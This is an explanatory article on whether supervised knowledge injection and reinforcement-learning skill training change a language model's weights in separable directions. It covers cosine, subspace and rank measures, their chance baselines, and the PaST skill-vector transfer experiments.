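# Knowledge injection and reinforcement-learning skill learning in language models: do their parameter updates separate?

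## Facts, skills and the two ways of training them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Developers first train it on an enormous general corpus (pretraining), then train it further for particular purposes (post-training). Post-training relies mainly on two methods. Supervised training makes the model more likely to produce a text it has been given, and is the usual way to add new facts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the good ones more likely. Developers increasingly use this method to teach reasoning and the use of software tools. Both methods change the same stored numbers, the model's weights. Several research groups have compared these changes to find out whether those that carry facts and those that carry skills are separate enough for a developer to make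 them independently and add them together.

### What a weight matrix does

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the stack as a stream. Each token enters as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

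Most of that computing is matrix multiplication: a vector $x$ meets a weight matrix $W$ and comes out as $xW$. The numbers in $W$ settle which patterns in $x$ come out strengthened and which disappear. Each layer has two parts that use such matrices. Attention moves information between positions in the text. Its query and key matrices (Q and K) work out how much each earlier token matters to the current one, and its value and output matrices (V and O) determine what to copy from those tokens into the stream. The other part, the MLP or feed-forward block, handles each position on its own:

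$$\text{FFN}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function. One common reading treats this as a memory. Each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ detects a pattern, and the matching row of $W_{\text{out}}$ is what the block adds to the stream when the pattern is present.

Many of the experiments on whether the updates separate use Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. According to *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text editing, the model has 28 layers and its vectors have 3,584 entries. Its MLP blocks use a variant with three matrices instead of two, each holding about 68 million weights. Each layer also has four attention matrices, so the model has 196 matrices across its layers. Together they hold about 6.5 billion weights, 87% of them in the MLP blocks.

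A weight update is the change in a weight matrix $W$ over a stage of training, $\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$. It has the same shape as $W$, and since $x(W + \Delta W) = xW + x\Delta W$, it acts like a second matrix whose output is added to that of the original. Updates from two training stages are therefore easy to add if the models have the same architecture. It is much harder to know whether a model with the summed update behaves like one that went through both stages.

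### Supervised training on text

Training proceeds in small steps. Each step computes a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly, and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the move. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the loss is the average surprise at the target text. With $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, $q$ for the prompt and $o$ for the target text of $|o|$ tokens,

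$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}).$$

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) uses the example of an invented person, Anya Briar Forger, who grew up in Princeton. If a model that hasn't learned this fact gives "Princeton" a probability of 0.001 after the words "Anya Briar Forger spent her early years in", the loss on that token is $-\ln 0.001$, about 6.9. The gradient pushes the score of "Princeton" up with a strength of 0.999, which is one minus its probability, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. If the step lifts the probability of "Princeton" to 0.01, the loss falls to 4.6, and a few more passes over the sentence can bring it close to zero. The push is strongest on the tokens in the text to which the model gave the lowest probability, and it doesn't depend on the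 model ever having generated them itself.

Continued pretraining applies the same loss to whole documents, with no separate prompt and every token as a target. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, call this unsupervised and reserve "supervised" for training on labelled pairs of inputs and outputs. Other researchers use SFT for both, which is reasonable because the loss is the same. Ovadia and colleagues also note that continued pretraining usually needs a much lower learning rate than pretraining did, because large steps can erase what the model learned earlier.

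### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

In reinforcement learning (RL) nobody supplies the target text. The model samples answers, a reward function scores them, and training raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its score. A common algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It draws a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, its reward $r_i$ measured against the rest of the group:

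$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the prompt asks for Forger's birth city and the four sampled answers are Boston, Princeton, Chicago and Boston. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. "Princeton" gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong answer gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The step makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the signal on prompts whose rewards vary little, which include the hardest ones. For example, a single right answer among 64 gets an advantage of about 7.9.

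Write $p_{i,t}$ for the probability that the model gives to token $t$ of answer $i$, and $p^{\text{ref}}_{i,t}$ for the probability that a frozen reference copy gives to the same token. In the simple case of one weight step per batch of samples, each token then contributes

$$c_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_{i,t}, \qquad \text{where } c_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i + \beta\left(\frac{p^{\text{ref}}_{i,t}}{p_{i,t}} - 1\right),$$

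and GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group.

The term with $\beta$ keeps the model close to a reference copy, usually the model as it was before RL, by penalizing the KL divergence between the two. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, $\text{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it isn't symmetric. If $p$ is a 90/10 split and $q$ is a 50/50 split, it is 0.37, but swapping them gives 0.51. Some later variants of GRPO drop the penalty and rely on clipping, which caps how much credit a single batch can give for changing a token's probability.

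*DeepSeekMath* also compares this gradient with the one for SFT. Both are sums of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over tokens, with a coefficient on each term. In SFT the coefficient is always 1 and the text comes from a dataset. In GRPO the coefficient can be negative, and the text is on-policy data, meaning that the model in training wrote it. Other methods have only one of these differences from SFT, and *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) classifies them on that basis. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains on the model's own correct answers and ignores the wrong ones, while direct preference optimization (DPO) contrasts good answers with bad ones from a fixed set of pairs.

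On-policy sampling also limits what RL can teach. If "Princeton" still has a probability of 0.001, about 0.4% of groups of four answers will contain it, and about 6% of groups of 64. In all the other groups every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. SFT doesn't have to wait for the model to sample the right answer, which largely explains why developers use it to add facts.

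Both kinds of training can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues proposed in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes $W$ and adds the scaled product of two thin trainable matrices: $W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The weight update, $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, therefore has rank at most $r$. For one of Qwen2.5-7B's MLP matrices, a LoRA of rank 16 trains about 360,000 numbers instead of 68 million. John Schulman and collaborators, in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), argue that this small capacity should limit SFT sooner than RL, because supervised text supplies information in proportion to its number of tokens, while a right-or-wrong reward supplies roughly one bit per answer, regardless of its length.

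### Where a fact ends and a skill begins

Knowledge injection is training meant to store new facts in a model's weights, so that the model can state them without seeing the source. Ovadia and colleagues define it more loosely, in operational terms, as any change to a model, made using a body of text, that raises its accuracy on factual questions about that text. Their definition includes retrieval, in which software looks up relevant passages and puts them in the prompt without changing the weights.

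A skill, such as multi-step reasoning, is a procedure that works across different content. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from tool use. A user asks a model to download an Instagram post, but the account is private, so the tool returns an error. A model trained on the tools' documentation recalled the right tool name, but after the error it began calling tools that don't exist. It had the facts about the tools but lacked a procedure for handling a failed call.

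Closed-book question answering, the standard test of injected knowledge, is a less tidy case. The model must answer from its weights, without a source text, so it needs both the fact and a way to get from the question's wording to that fact. Allen-Zhu and Li showed that a model can store a fact without being able to retrieve it when questioned. They pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of those people, and tested them on questions about the other half. When each person had only one biography, in one fixed form, the models could reproduce the text but answered hardly any of the questions. Accuracy rose sharply when the pretraining data presented the same facts in varied wordings and orders.

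*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines this gap by distinguishing between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model encodes a fact if it gets it right more than half the time in at least one setting that recreates the original context, such as a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. It knows the fact only if it also answers each of four questions correctly more than half the time, two asked in the direction of the source text and two in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. In the paper's tests, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step thinking they couldn't recall 25–33% of them.

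So recall on request is a skill by the definition above, because it is a procedure that applies to facts of every kind. An experiment that trains on documents and tests with closed-book questions measures storage and retrieval together. Training data can also mix the two. Developers who inject knowledge often add synthetic questions and answers about the documents, and *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) suggests that such questions may help a model learn how to use knowledge as well as store it. An update from this kind of SFT is hardly a pure "fact update".

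### Why the question matters

A model's stored knowledge stops at the date of its training data. Retrieval can supply newer facts, and Ovadia and colleagues found that it consistently beat training on the documents. But the model must process the retrieved passages again at every query, and Tang and colleagues add that retrieval often struggles when an answer depends on distant parts of a large corpus. For these reasons, researchers are still interested in writing facts into the weights.

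New facts arrive often, though, and RL takes a lot of compute. For each training question, *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens each, and the model had to generate them all before it could take a training step. Developers therefore prefer to run RL rarely, and they tend to run it late in training. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) describes SFT on more than a million examples, followed by two stages of RL, the second with GRPO. Training on new facts after RL may damage what RL taught, and repeating RL for every batch of facts would take too much compute. If the knowledge and RL updates were separate, a developer could run RL once, keep its update, and add it to each model trained on new facts.

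Tang and colleagues think this works. They say that SFT on documents and RL change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. If so, facts and skills would be inherently separable, and the skill part could be transferred from one subject to another.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the separation to the training method. It argues that RL changes the model's outputs only a little at each step, and that the structure left by pretraining steers RL's weight updates away from the directions in which the weight matrices act most strongly, while SFT moves along them. If this is right, RL should change the weights in much the same way whatever it teaches, so this account and Tang's predict different results for the crossed cases (a skill taught by SFT, or factual recall trained by RL).

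Other work gives reason to expect that knowledge and skill updates won't separate cleanly. Yang and colleagues argue that RL can act on factual recall directly, by making the model more likely to give correct answers that it already stores but rarely produces. If retrieving a fact uses the same weights that store it, an RL update that improves recall would have to change those weights, even when its average direction looks unrelated to that of an SFT update.

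## How the separation of two weight updates is measured

Calling two updates separate can mean that they point in different directions, change different weights, lie in different subspaces or affect different abilities. Researchers have a measure for each kind of separation, and two updates can look separate on one measure while overlapping heavily on another.

### Cosine similarity and its chance value

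The most common measure treats each update as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists. For updates $A$ and $B$ of the same shape,

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{\langle A,B\rangle}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F},\qquad \langle A,B\rangle=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij},$$

where $\|A\|_F=\sqrt{\langle A,A\rangle}$, the Frobenius norm, is the length of the list. The cosine is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. Size drops out, so an update can have a cosine of 1 with another that is a hundred times larger.

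A cosine near zero is hard to interpret because unrelated updates also have one. Suppose the $N$ entries of $A$ and $B$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviations $s$ and $t$. The inner product is then a sum of $N$ random terms, with mean zero and standard deviation $st\sqrt{N}$, while the product of the lengths is about $stN$. The cosine therefore has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{N}$. A 3584 × 3584 matrix has about 12.8 million entries, so the standard deviation is 1/3584, or 0.00028. The average over 196 independent matrices of this size would have a standard deviation 14 times smaller, or 0.00002.

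*Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) confirms the rule by sampling. In 99.9% of random pairs of vectors with 8,129 entries, the cosine was within ±0.036, the same range the formula gives. By the same rule, two random vectors with 6.5 billion entries, the number of parameters in Qwen2.5-7B's layers, would typically have a cosine of about $10^{-5}$. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports an average cosine of about this size between RL updates for different tasks, and treats this near-orthogonality as a reason why the tasks don't interfere, even though random vectors would be about as close to orthogonal.

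Independent random entries are also a weak baseline, because real updates have structure. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum with one term per token, and each term combines the vector that entered the matrix with an error signal at its output. If two kinds of training feed similar vectors into the matrix, their updates tend to share input directions even if they have nothing else in common. In the extreme case, the updates are $A=ua^\top$ and $B=ub^\top$, with the same input direction $u$. The cosine of the two matrices is then the cosine of $a$ and $b$, which have only 3,584 entries each. For random $a$ and $b$, its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{3584}$, or 0.017, which is sixty times the standard deviation for matrices with independent entries. A cosine of 0.005 would be 18 standard deviations from zero under the independent-entries baseline, but less than a third of a standard deviation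 from zero if the updates share an input direction.

Researchers can build a stricter baseline from the updates themselves, by scrambling one of them many times and recomputing the cosine. The choice of scrambling matters a lot. Shuffling all the entries of $B$, or randomly rotating both its input side and its output side, brings the spread back to about 1/3584. Rotating only the output side (or, more crudely, shuffling whole columns) keeps the input directions of $B$. The standard deviation is then

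$$\frac{\|A^\top B\|_F}{\sqrt{3584}\,\|A\|_F\|B\|_F},$$

which reaches 0.017 in the extreme case above. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, compared real cosines with random matrices of the same shapes. They looked at 12 cases in which RL or preference training followed SFT, and in nine of them the cosine between the stages differed significantly from chance (six negative, three positive). So the small values weren't just noise by that test, although the test doesn't allow for shared input directions.

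Interpreting a cosine also requires an upper reference point, which is the cosine between two updates that should be similar. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, trained all the weights of a small Qwen model on instructions, Wikipedia or code, and repeated each run with a new random seed and a new sample of data. Repeats on the same kind of data had cosines of only 0.08 to 0.19. Runs on different kinds of data had cosines of 0.003 to 0.006, although all of them used the same supervised loss. Evidently, two updates can be nearly orthogonal even when the training method is the same. Tang and colleagues found in their controls that SFT updates were much closer to other SFT updates than to RL updates. However, their SFT sets came from one benchmark and had the same format, so either the method or the material could explain the similarity.

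Two training runs can reach the same solution even when the cosine between their updates is low. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA twice with the same loss and different seeds. The cosine between the two updates was between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate. Their strongest output directions agreed almost perfectly (0.99), but their input directions didn't, because LoRA starts one of its two matrices from random values. The loss hardly rose when the researchers interpolated between the two updates, which suggests that both runs had found much the same function.

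These comparisons are valid only if the subtraction used the model that training started from. Qi and colleagues report a cosine of 0.98 between an SFT update and a GRPO update, both measured from Qwen3-14B, and conclude that the algorithm hardly affects direction when data and compute match. But Zhu and colleagues list the same two models as descendants of a different checkpoint, Qwen3-14B-Base. If that is right, both measured updates include the whole difference between the two Qwen checkpoints, which would push their cosine toward 1 whatever the training did. The sizes of the updates fit this explanation. The SFT and GRPO differences are 8.4% and 8.25% of the length of the weights, while four other maths RL runs from a base model in the same paper come to 0.5% or less. If the GRPO difference were almost entirely the difference between the checkpoints, and SFT had added something orthogonal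 to it, the cosine would be 8.25/8.4, or 0.98.

### Which weights changed

Another measure ignores direction and compares the positions of the weights that changed. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the sets of positions that two updates changed, their Jaccard overlap is

$$J=\frac{|S_A\cap S_B|}{|S_A\cup S_B|}.$$

If two updates change shares $p$ and $q$ of the weights at random, their expected overlap is about $pq/(p+q-pq)$. When each changes 60% of the weights, this is 0.36/0.84, or about 0.43, so even a large overlap can arise by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs from one starting model and found an overlap of 0.58 in a query matrix, where chance would give 0.43.

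Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, divide the intersection by the size of one set instead of the union. The overlap expected by chance is then the share of all weights that are in the other set. In a pair of runs on different data, one run changed 36.7% of the weights and the other 14.6%. The smaller set covered 26.7% of the larger one, and the larger covered 67.1% of the smaller. Both percentages are 1.83 times chance. The two ratios always match because they are calculated from the same intersection, and this ratio is the one to compare across experiments.

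Set overlap counts a tiny change the same as a large one, so the result depends on the tolerance used to decide whether a weight has changed. It also depends on the number format, because bf16 rounds small changes away. Set overlap ignores the sign of each change, so an update and its exact negative have a Jaccard overlap of 1.

### Singular vectors and principal angles

Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into separate routes from input to output:

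$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

When $x$ is multiplied by $W$, route $i$ takes the component of $x$ along $u_i$, scales it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along $v_i$. The $u_i$ are orthogonal to one another, and so are the $v_i$. The routes with the largest singular values are the matrix's principal directions, along which it acts most strongly. *GCPO* (2026), a paper on instability in RL, describes them as "a structural proxy, not a literal partition of semantic knowledge", which means they don't literally mark where the model keeps its knowledge.

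To compare the leading directions of two matrices, researchers usually compare whole subspaces. Matching singular vectors one at a time can mislead, because a vector may have a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{n}$ with every member of a set of $n$ orthogonal directions that together span the entire space, as *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) points out. Put the $k$ leading singular vectors of each matrix, all from the input side or all from the output side, into the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. The principal angles are

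$$\theta_i=\arccos s_i,\qquad s_i=\text{the } i\text{th singular value of } Q_A^\top Q_B.$$

The smallest angle is between the best-matching pair of directions in the two subspaces, the next is between the best-matching pair among the remaining directions, and so on. As *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) explains, 0° means a shared direction and 90° an orthogonal one. The average of $\cos^2\theta_i$ gives a single overlap score, which is expected to be $k/n$ by chance. With $k = 16$ directions in $n = 3{,}584$ dimensions, that is 0.0045, and even the best-matching pair would typically be about 82° apart. Angles near 90° are therefore expected by chance, as are cosines near zero.

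Altaf measured both cosine similarity and subspace overlap on the same updates, and the two measures gave different results. The small Qwen model's updates from instructions, Wikipedia and code had cosines of 0.006 or less, so they look unrelated by that measure. But the overlaps between their 16 leading output directions were 0.20 to 0.22, about five times the roughly 0.04 expected for random subspaces.

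The overlap score also has a weakness, because it ignores the sign of a weight change and can miss differences that the cosine detects. In Altaf's preference-training experiments, one run used DPO on real preferences, and a control swapped the good and bad answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. The real run's overlap was 0.27 with the control and 0.28 with a second real run, while the cosines were 0.040 and 0.084, respectively.

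Principal angles can also compare a weight matrix with itself before and after training, to see how far its principal subspaces have rotated. Zhu and colleagues use them this way, alongside a measure of how far the singular values drift:

$$\frac{\|\sigma(W_{\text{after}})-\sigma(W_{\text{before}})\|_2}{\|\sigma(W_{\text{before}})\|_2}.$$

The size of an update limits how much it can change the singular values of a weight matrix and rotate its principal subspaces. No singular value can change by more than $\|\Delta W\|_2$, the largest singular value of the update. For the top-$k$ subspaces, the sine of the largest rotation angle is at most about $\|\Delta W\|_2/(\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1})$. A small enough update therefore leaves the singular values and the well-separated principal subspaces nearly intact, whatever its direction. Because RL updates are usually much smaller than SFT updates, researchers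 have to compare an RL update with another of the same size to show that RL avoids the principal directions and doesn't just change the weights less.

Stable singular values are weak evidence about behaviour, because rotating a matrix changes its output but not its singular values. Qi and colleagues found that the lists of singular values before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.9999 in every model they checked, including one in which SFT had changed the weights by 29% of their norm.

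Two further measures locate an update relative to the original matrix. Zhu and colleagues rebuild $W$ from its top $k$ routes, call the largest entries of the result "principal weights", and calculate what share of the changed weights are principal. The share expected by chance is the share of all weights that are principal. Qi and colleagues rewrite the update in the singular directions of $W$, as $P=U^\top\Delta W\,V$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the $u_i$ and $v_i$. Diagonal entries of $P$ strengthen or weaken existing routes, and off-diagonal entries connect the input of one route to the output of another. If $W$ isn't square, $P$ doesn't capture the whole update. In 14 of 17 RL updates, the diagonal held 0.1% or less of the squared length. A random update to a 3584 × 3584 matrix would put only 0.03% there, so a small share doesn't by itself show that RL avoids the diagonal.

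### Rank

The rank of an update is the number of independent directions it uses. Mukherjee and colleagues found ranks above 99% of the maximum in models trained with RL or preference methods, even though most of the weights hadn't changed. Altaf shows how much such figures depend on the definition of rank. When every singular value above 1% of the largest was counted, an SFT update had 97% of full rank, close to the 99.6% for pure noise. Stable rank, $\|\Delta W\|_F^2/\|\Delta W\|_2^2$, gives more weight to the strongest directions, and it was 4.5 times lower for the same update than for noise. (For a random square matrix of size $n$, the stable rank is about $n/4$, so 896 when $n$ is 3,584.) Both figures are correct, since the update had a few strong directions and many weak ones. A low stable rank doesn't show that the model has learned something coherent, because Altaf's most concentrated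 updates came from training on Wikipedia text with its words in random order.

Rank doesn't show which directions an update uses, but two updates of high enough rank can't occupy completely separate subspaces. Subspaces of dimension $r_1$ and $r_2$ in an $n$-dimensional space must share at least $r_1+r_2-n$ dimensions, so two updates that each have 97% of full rank share at least 94% of the dimensions. In full fine-tuning, "disjoint subspaces" can therefore only refer to the updates' strongest directions.

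### Why zero cosine doesn't mean separate effects

Two small matrices are enough to show the gap between orthogonal updates and separate ones:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two updates have an inner product of $1-1=0$, so their cosine is zero. But each has full rank, so both span the whole plane and the principal angles between their subspaces are 0°. They also change the same two weights.

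How much their effects overlap depends on the inputs. For an input $(x_1,x_2)$, $A$ produces $(x_1,x_2)$ and $B$ produces $(x_1,-x_2)$, and the inner product of these outputs is $x_1^2-x_2^2$. If both coordinates have mean zero and variance 1, the expected value is zero. If the variances are 9 and 1, it is $9-1=8$. Each output then has an expected squared length of 10, so two orthogonal updates produce outputs with an alignment of 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. In general,

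$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle xA,\,xB\rangle=\operatorname{tr}(A^\top\Sigma B),\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}[x^\top x],$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs if their mean is zero. This reduces to a multiple of $\langle A,B\rangle$ when $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity, meaning that the inputs vary equally in all directions and without correlation.

Tang and colleagues rely on that special case. They argue that orthogonal knowledge and skill updates produce signals that don't interfere. They assume that layer normalization, which rescales the vectors inside the network, makes the inputs vary about equally in every direction. But normalization fixes the overall scale of each vector and doesn't equalize the variance across directions. Also, the attention output matrix and the last matrix of the MLP block don't get their inputs directly from a normalization step.

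Even with equal input variances, the cosine between two updates only describes how their outputs overlap on average. Suppose one update's only nonzero entry is a 1 at the top left, and another's is a 1 at the bottom left. They share no weights and their cosine is zero. But their outputs, $(x_1,0)$ and $(x_2,0)$, lie on the same line for every input, so they reinforce each other when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign and oppose each other when the signs differ. Tang and colleagues prove that in high dimensions, if an update spreads its strength over many directions, the overlap on any single input will be close to the average. Judging by Altaf's measurements, real updates fall between these two cases, with a few strong directions but most of their squared length spread over many weaker ones. It is safest to run ordinary text through the model, collect $xA$ and $xB$ at each matrix, and compare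 them directly.

### Adding, removing and freezing

Behavioural tests change the weights and check which abilities change with them. They need controls too, because almost any large change damages a model.

Altaf took a small Qwen3 model that scored 64.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after post-training, and added a random update as large as the one from post-training. The random update was nearly orthogonal to the real one, with a cosine of about zero, but this didn't protect the skill, and accuracy fell to 11.9%. Some of that drop came from answers that ran past the length limit, but the share of finished answers that were right also fell, from 66% to 28%. In a related test on the base model, Altaf used a random update with exactly the same singular values as the real one, and accuracy fell from 59.5% to 5.8%. An update's size and rank evidently don't determine what it does.

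That random update was about 13% of the length of the weights, far larger than most RL updates. A very small update may do little harm in any direction. So if a developer adds a skill vector to a model and the model still recalls its facts, the vector's small size could explain this as well as its direction could.

Removal tests have the same problem. When Qi and colleagues removed the diagonal part of an SFT update to an 8-billion-weight model, its score on maths tests fell by 4.3 points. Removing a random part of the same size lowered the score by 15.2 points, so the model depended unusually little on the diagonal. In a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on the outputs of a much larger one, removing the diagonal lowered the score by 20.3 points, compared with 5.0 for a random part. Removing a part also shrinks the whole update, which can affect accuracy by itself. When Altaf shrank an entire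 post-training update by about a quarter, GSM8K accuracy rose from 62.3% to 65.8%, a bigger gain than from any edit aimed at particular singular directions.

Intervening during training can provide stronger evidence than a correlation. *GCPO* observes that accuracy in RL runs tends to fall after steps that overlap unusually strongly with the principal subspaces. *GCPO* then deliberately increased this overlap, and accuracy fell further with larger increases.

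Freezing tests train some weights and hold the rest fixed, to check whether the trained weights are enough for learning. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an RL run while training only the weights that had changed the first time. The new model scored 72.2% on a maths benchmark, against 69.8% for the model from the first run. Those weights were therefore enough to learn the skill, but the test doesn't show whether they also store facts.

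A convincing experiment would have to measure both factual recall and the skill. Let $F$ be an update from training on documents and $S$ an update from RL. The experiment needs four models: the original, one with $F$, one with $S$ and one with both. If the updates separate, $F$ should improve recall by the same amount with or without $S$, and $S$ should improve the skill by the same amount with or without $F$. Closed-book questions test storage and retrieval together, so completing sentences from the documents would be a better test of storage. Reasoning problems that include every fact they require in the prompt would be a better test of skill.

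For the geometric comparison, the experiment should report cosines and principal angles for the same matrices, and the overlap of their outputs on real text. Repeat runs with new seeds would show how similar two updates can get. Copies of $S$ with a randomly rotated output side would show how similar unrelated updates are, since they keep the size and input directions of $S$. These copies can also serve as the behavioural control. If the model recalls the facts as well after a rotated copy is added as it does after $S$ is added, the direction of the RL update isn't what protects them.

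## The view that facts and skills are written in orthogonal directions

The most direct evidence for separate updates comes from Tang and colleagues, who presented their work at the ACL conference in July 2026. They began with a practical problem in answering questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages. Wang, one of the paper's three authors, writes in a blog post that models answer nearly all of the questions correctly when the passage is in the prompt, but fewer than half after SFT on the passage when the prompt contains only the question. In one example, the model was trained on a passage about European Union law, which said that Directives don't generally allow citizens to sue other citizens. When asked what generally doesn't allow this, the model gave a vague answer about legal liability and didn't mention Directives.

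Tang and colleagues concluded that SFT had stored the passage without teaching the model how to find information in it. RL can teach that skill, but repeating it for every new document would take too much compute. They therefore examined whether RL's changes to the weights could be extracted and reused.

### Measuring the angle

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five documents from LooGLE, a benchmark whose documents average more than 21,000 tokens. They first ran SFT on summaries of the text and reconstructions of the text from summaries, then on questions and answers. The model generated all of this data itself. They then ran GRPO on questions of the same kind without the document in the prompt, using GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. The cosine between the SFT and GRPO updates, averaged over the matrices, was −0.0018, an angle of 90.1°.

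The cosine was almost the same on other tasks, at −0.0019 on SQuAD and −0.0020 on ToolBench, a benchmark of software tools. The ToolBench experiment replaced GRPO with PPO, an older RL algorithm that uses a second network to predict the reward of an unfinished answer, and its reward came partly from a simulated tool server. The near-zero value therefore doesn't depend on one reward or one RL algorithm.

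Unrelated updates would also have a cosine near zero, so Tang and colleagues compared updates of the same kind as a control. SFT updates from different LooGLE documents had an average cosine of 0.031, and RL updates from different documents averaged 0.026. When they paired an SFT update with an RL update from different documents, the cosine stayed near zero (−0.0007 and −0.0011). RL updates from different documents were therefore more similar to each other than to SFT updates from the same documents. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that knowledge and skills occupy "disentangled subspaces" of the weights.

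A further argument connects the angle between the updates to the model's behaviour. Let $A$ be the SFT update of a matrix, $B$ its RL update and $x$ an input vector. If the inputs are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction, the expected overlap of the signals $xA$ and $xB$ is proportional to $\langle A,B\rangle$, so it is zero for orthogonal updates. For individual inputs, Tang and colleagues use the Hanson–Wright inequality, which implies that if the entries of $x$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the overlap rarely differs from its average by much more than $\sigma^2\|AB^\top\|_F$.

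According to this view, the fact and skill signals stay nearly perpendicular for almost every input, and later layers can use each without interference from the other.

### The skill vector

If the RL update doesn't depend on the facts that the model learned before it, it should also work in a model that has learned different facts. Tang and colleagues call their method for doing this Parametric Skill Transfer, or PaST. They run SFT and then RL on a source set of documents, and subtract the first set of weights from the second:

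$$v=\theta_S^{\text{RL}}-\theta_S^{\text{SFT}}.$$

This difference is the skill vector. They then run SFT, without RL, on the target documents and add the vector at the end:

$$\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_T^{\text{SFT}}+\lambda v.$$

$\lambda$ is 1 in every experiment. The vector $v$ is measured from the SFT model rather than the original model, so it excludes the update that stored the source documents.

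RL could still have learned something specific to the source documents, and $v$ would contain it. To reduce this, PaST extracts the vector in several rounds, each with new documents. Round $k$ starts with SFT on its own documents, adds the vector from the previous round, and runs RL from there. The new vector is

$$v_k=\theta_k^{\text{RL}}-\theta_k^{\text{SFT}},\qquad \text{where RL starts from } \theta_k^{\text{SFT}}+v_{k-1}.$$

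Habits that helped only with the first documents earn no reward in the second round, so RL may replace them with more general ones. On SQuAD, two rounds of 50 passages gave 56.9% accuracy, while a single round of 100 gave 49.9% with the same number of training steps. Other comparisons show a smaller effect. On LooGLE, accuracy was 42.9% with all ten source documents in one round and 45.3% with five rounds of two, but 42.1% with ten rounds of one, seemingly because such small rounds give RL too narrow a signal.

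### What the transfers achieved

The SQuAD experiments tested the base version of Qwen2.5-7B after SFT on 1, 200 or 2,067 passages. The SFT data consisted of the passages and lists of their implications, which either the model itself or GPT-4.1 wrote. Tang and colleagues took their baselines from the paper that introduced SEAL, a method that trains a model to write better training material for itself. Closed-book accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

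| Training on the target passages | 1 passage | 200 passages | 2,067 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 | 29.0 |
| Passages alone | 33.5 | 36.0 | 31.2 |
| Passages and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 50.6 | 43.4 |
| Passages and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 59.4 | 49.2 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 58.2 | 46.4 |
| Own implications, then the skill vector (two rounds) | 56.9 | 58.7 | 49.2 |

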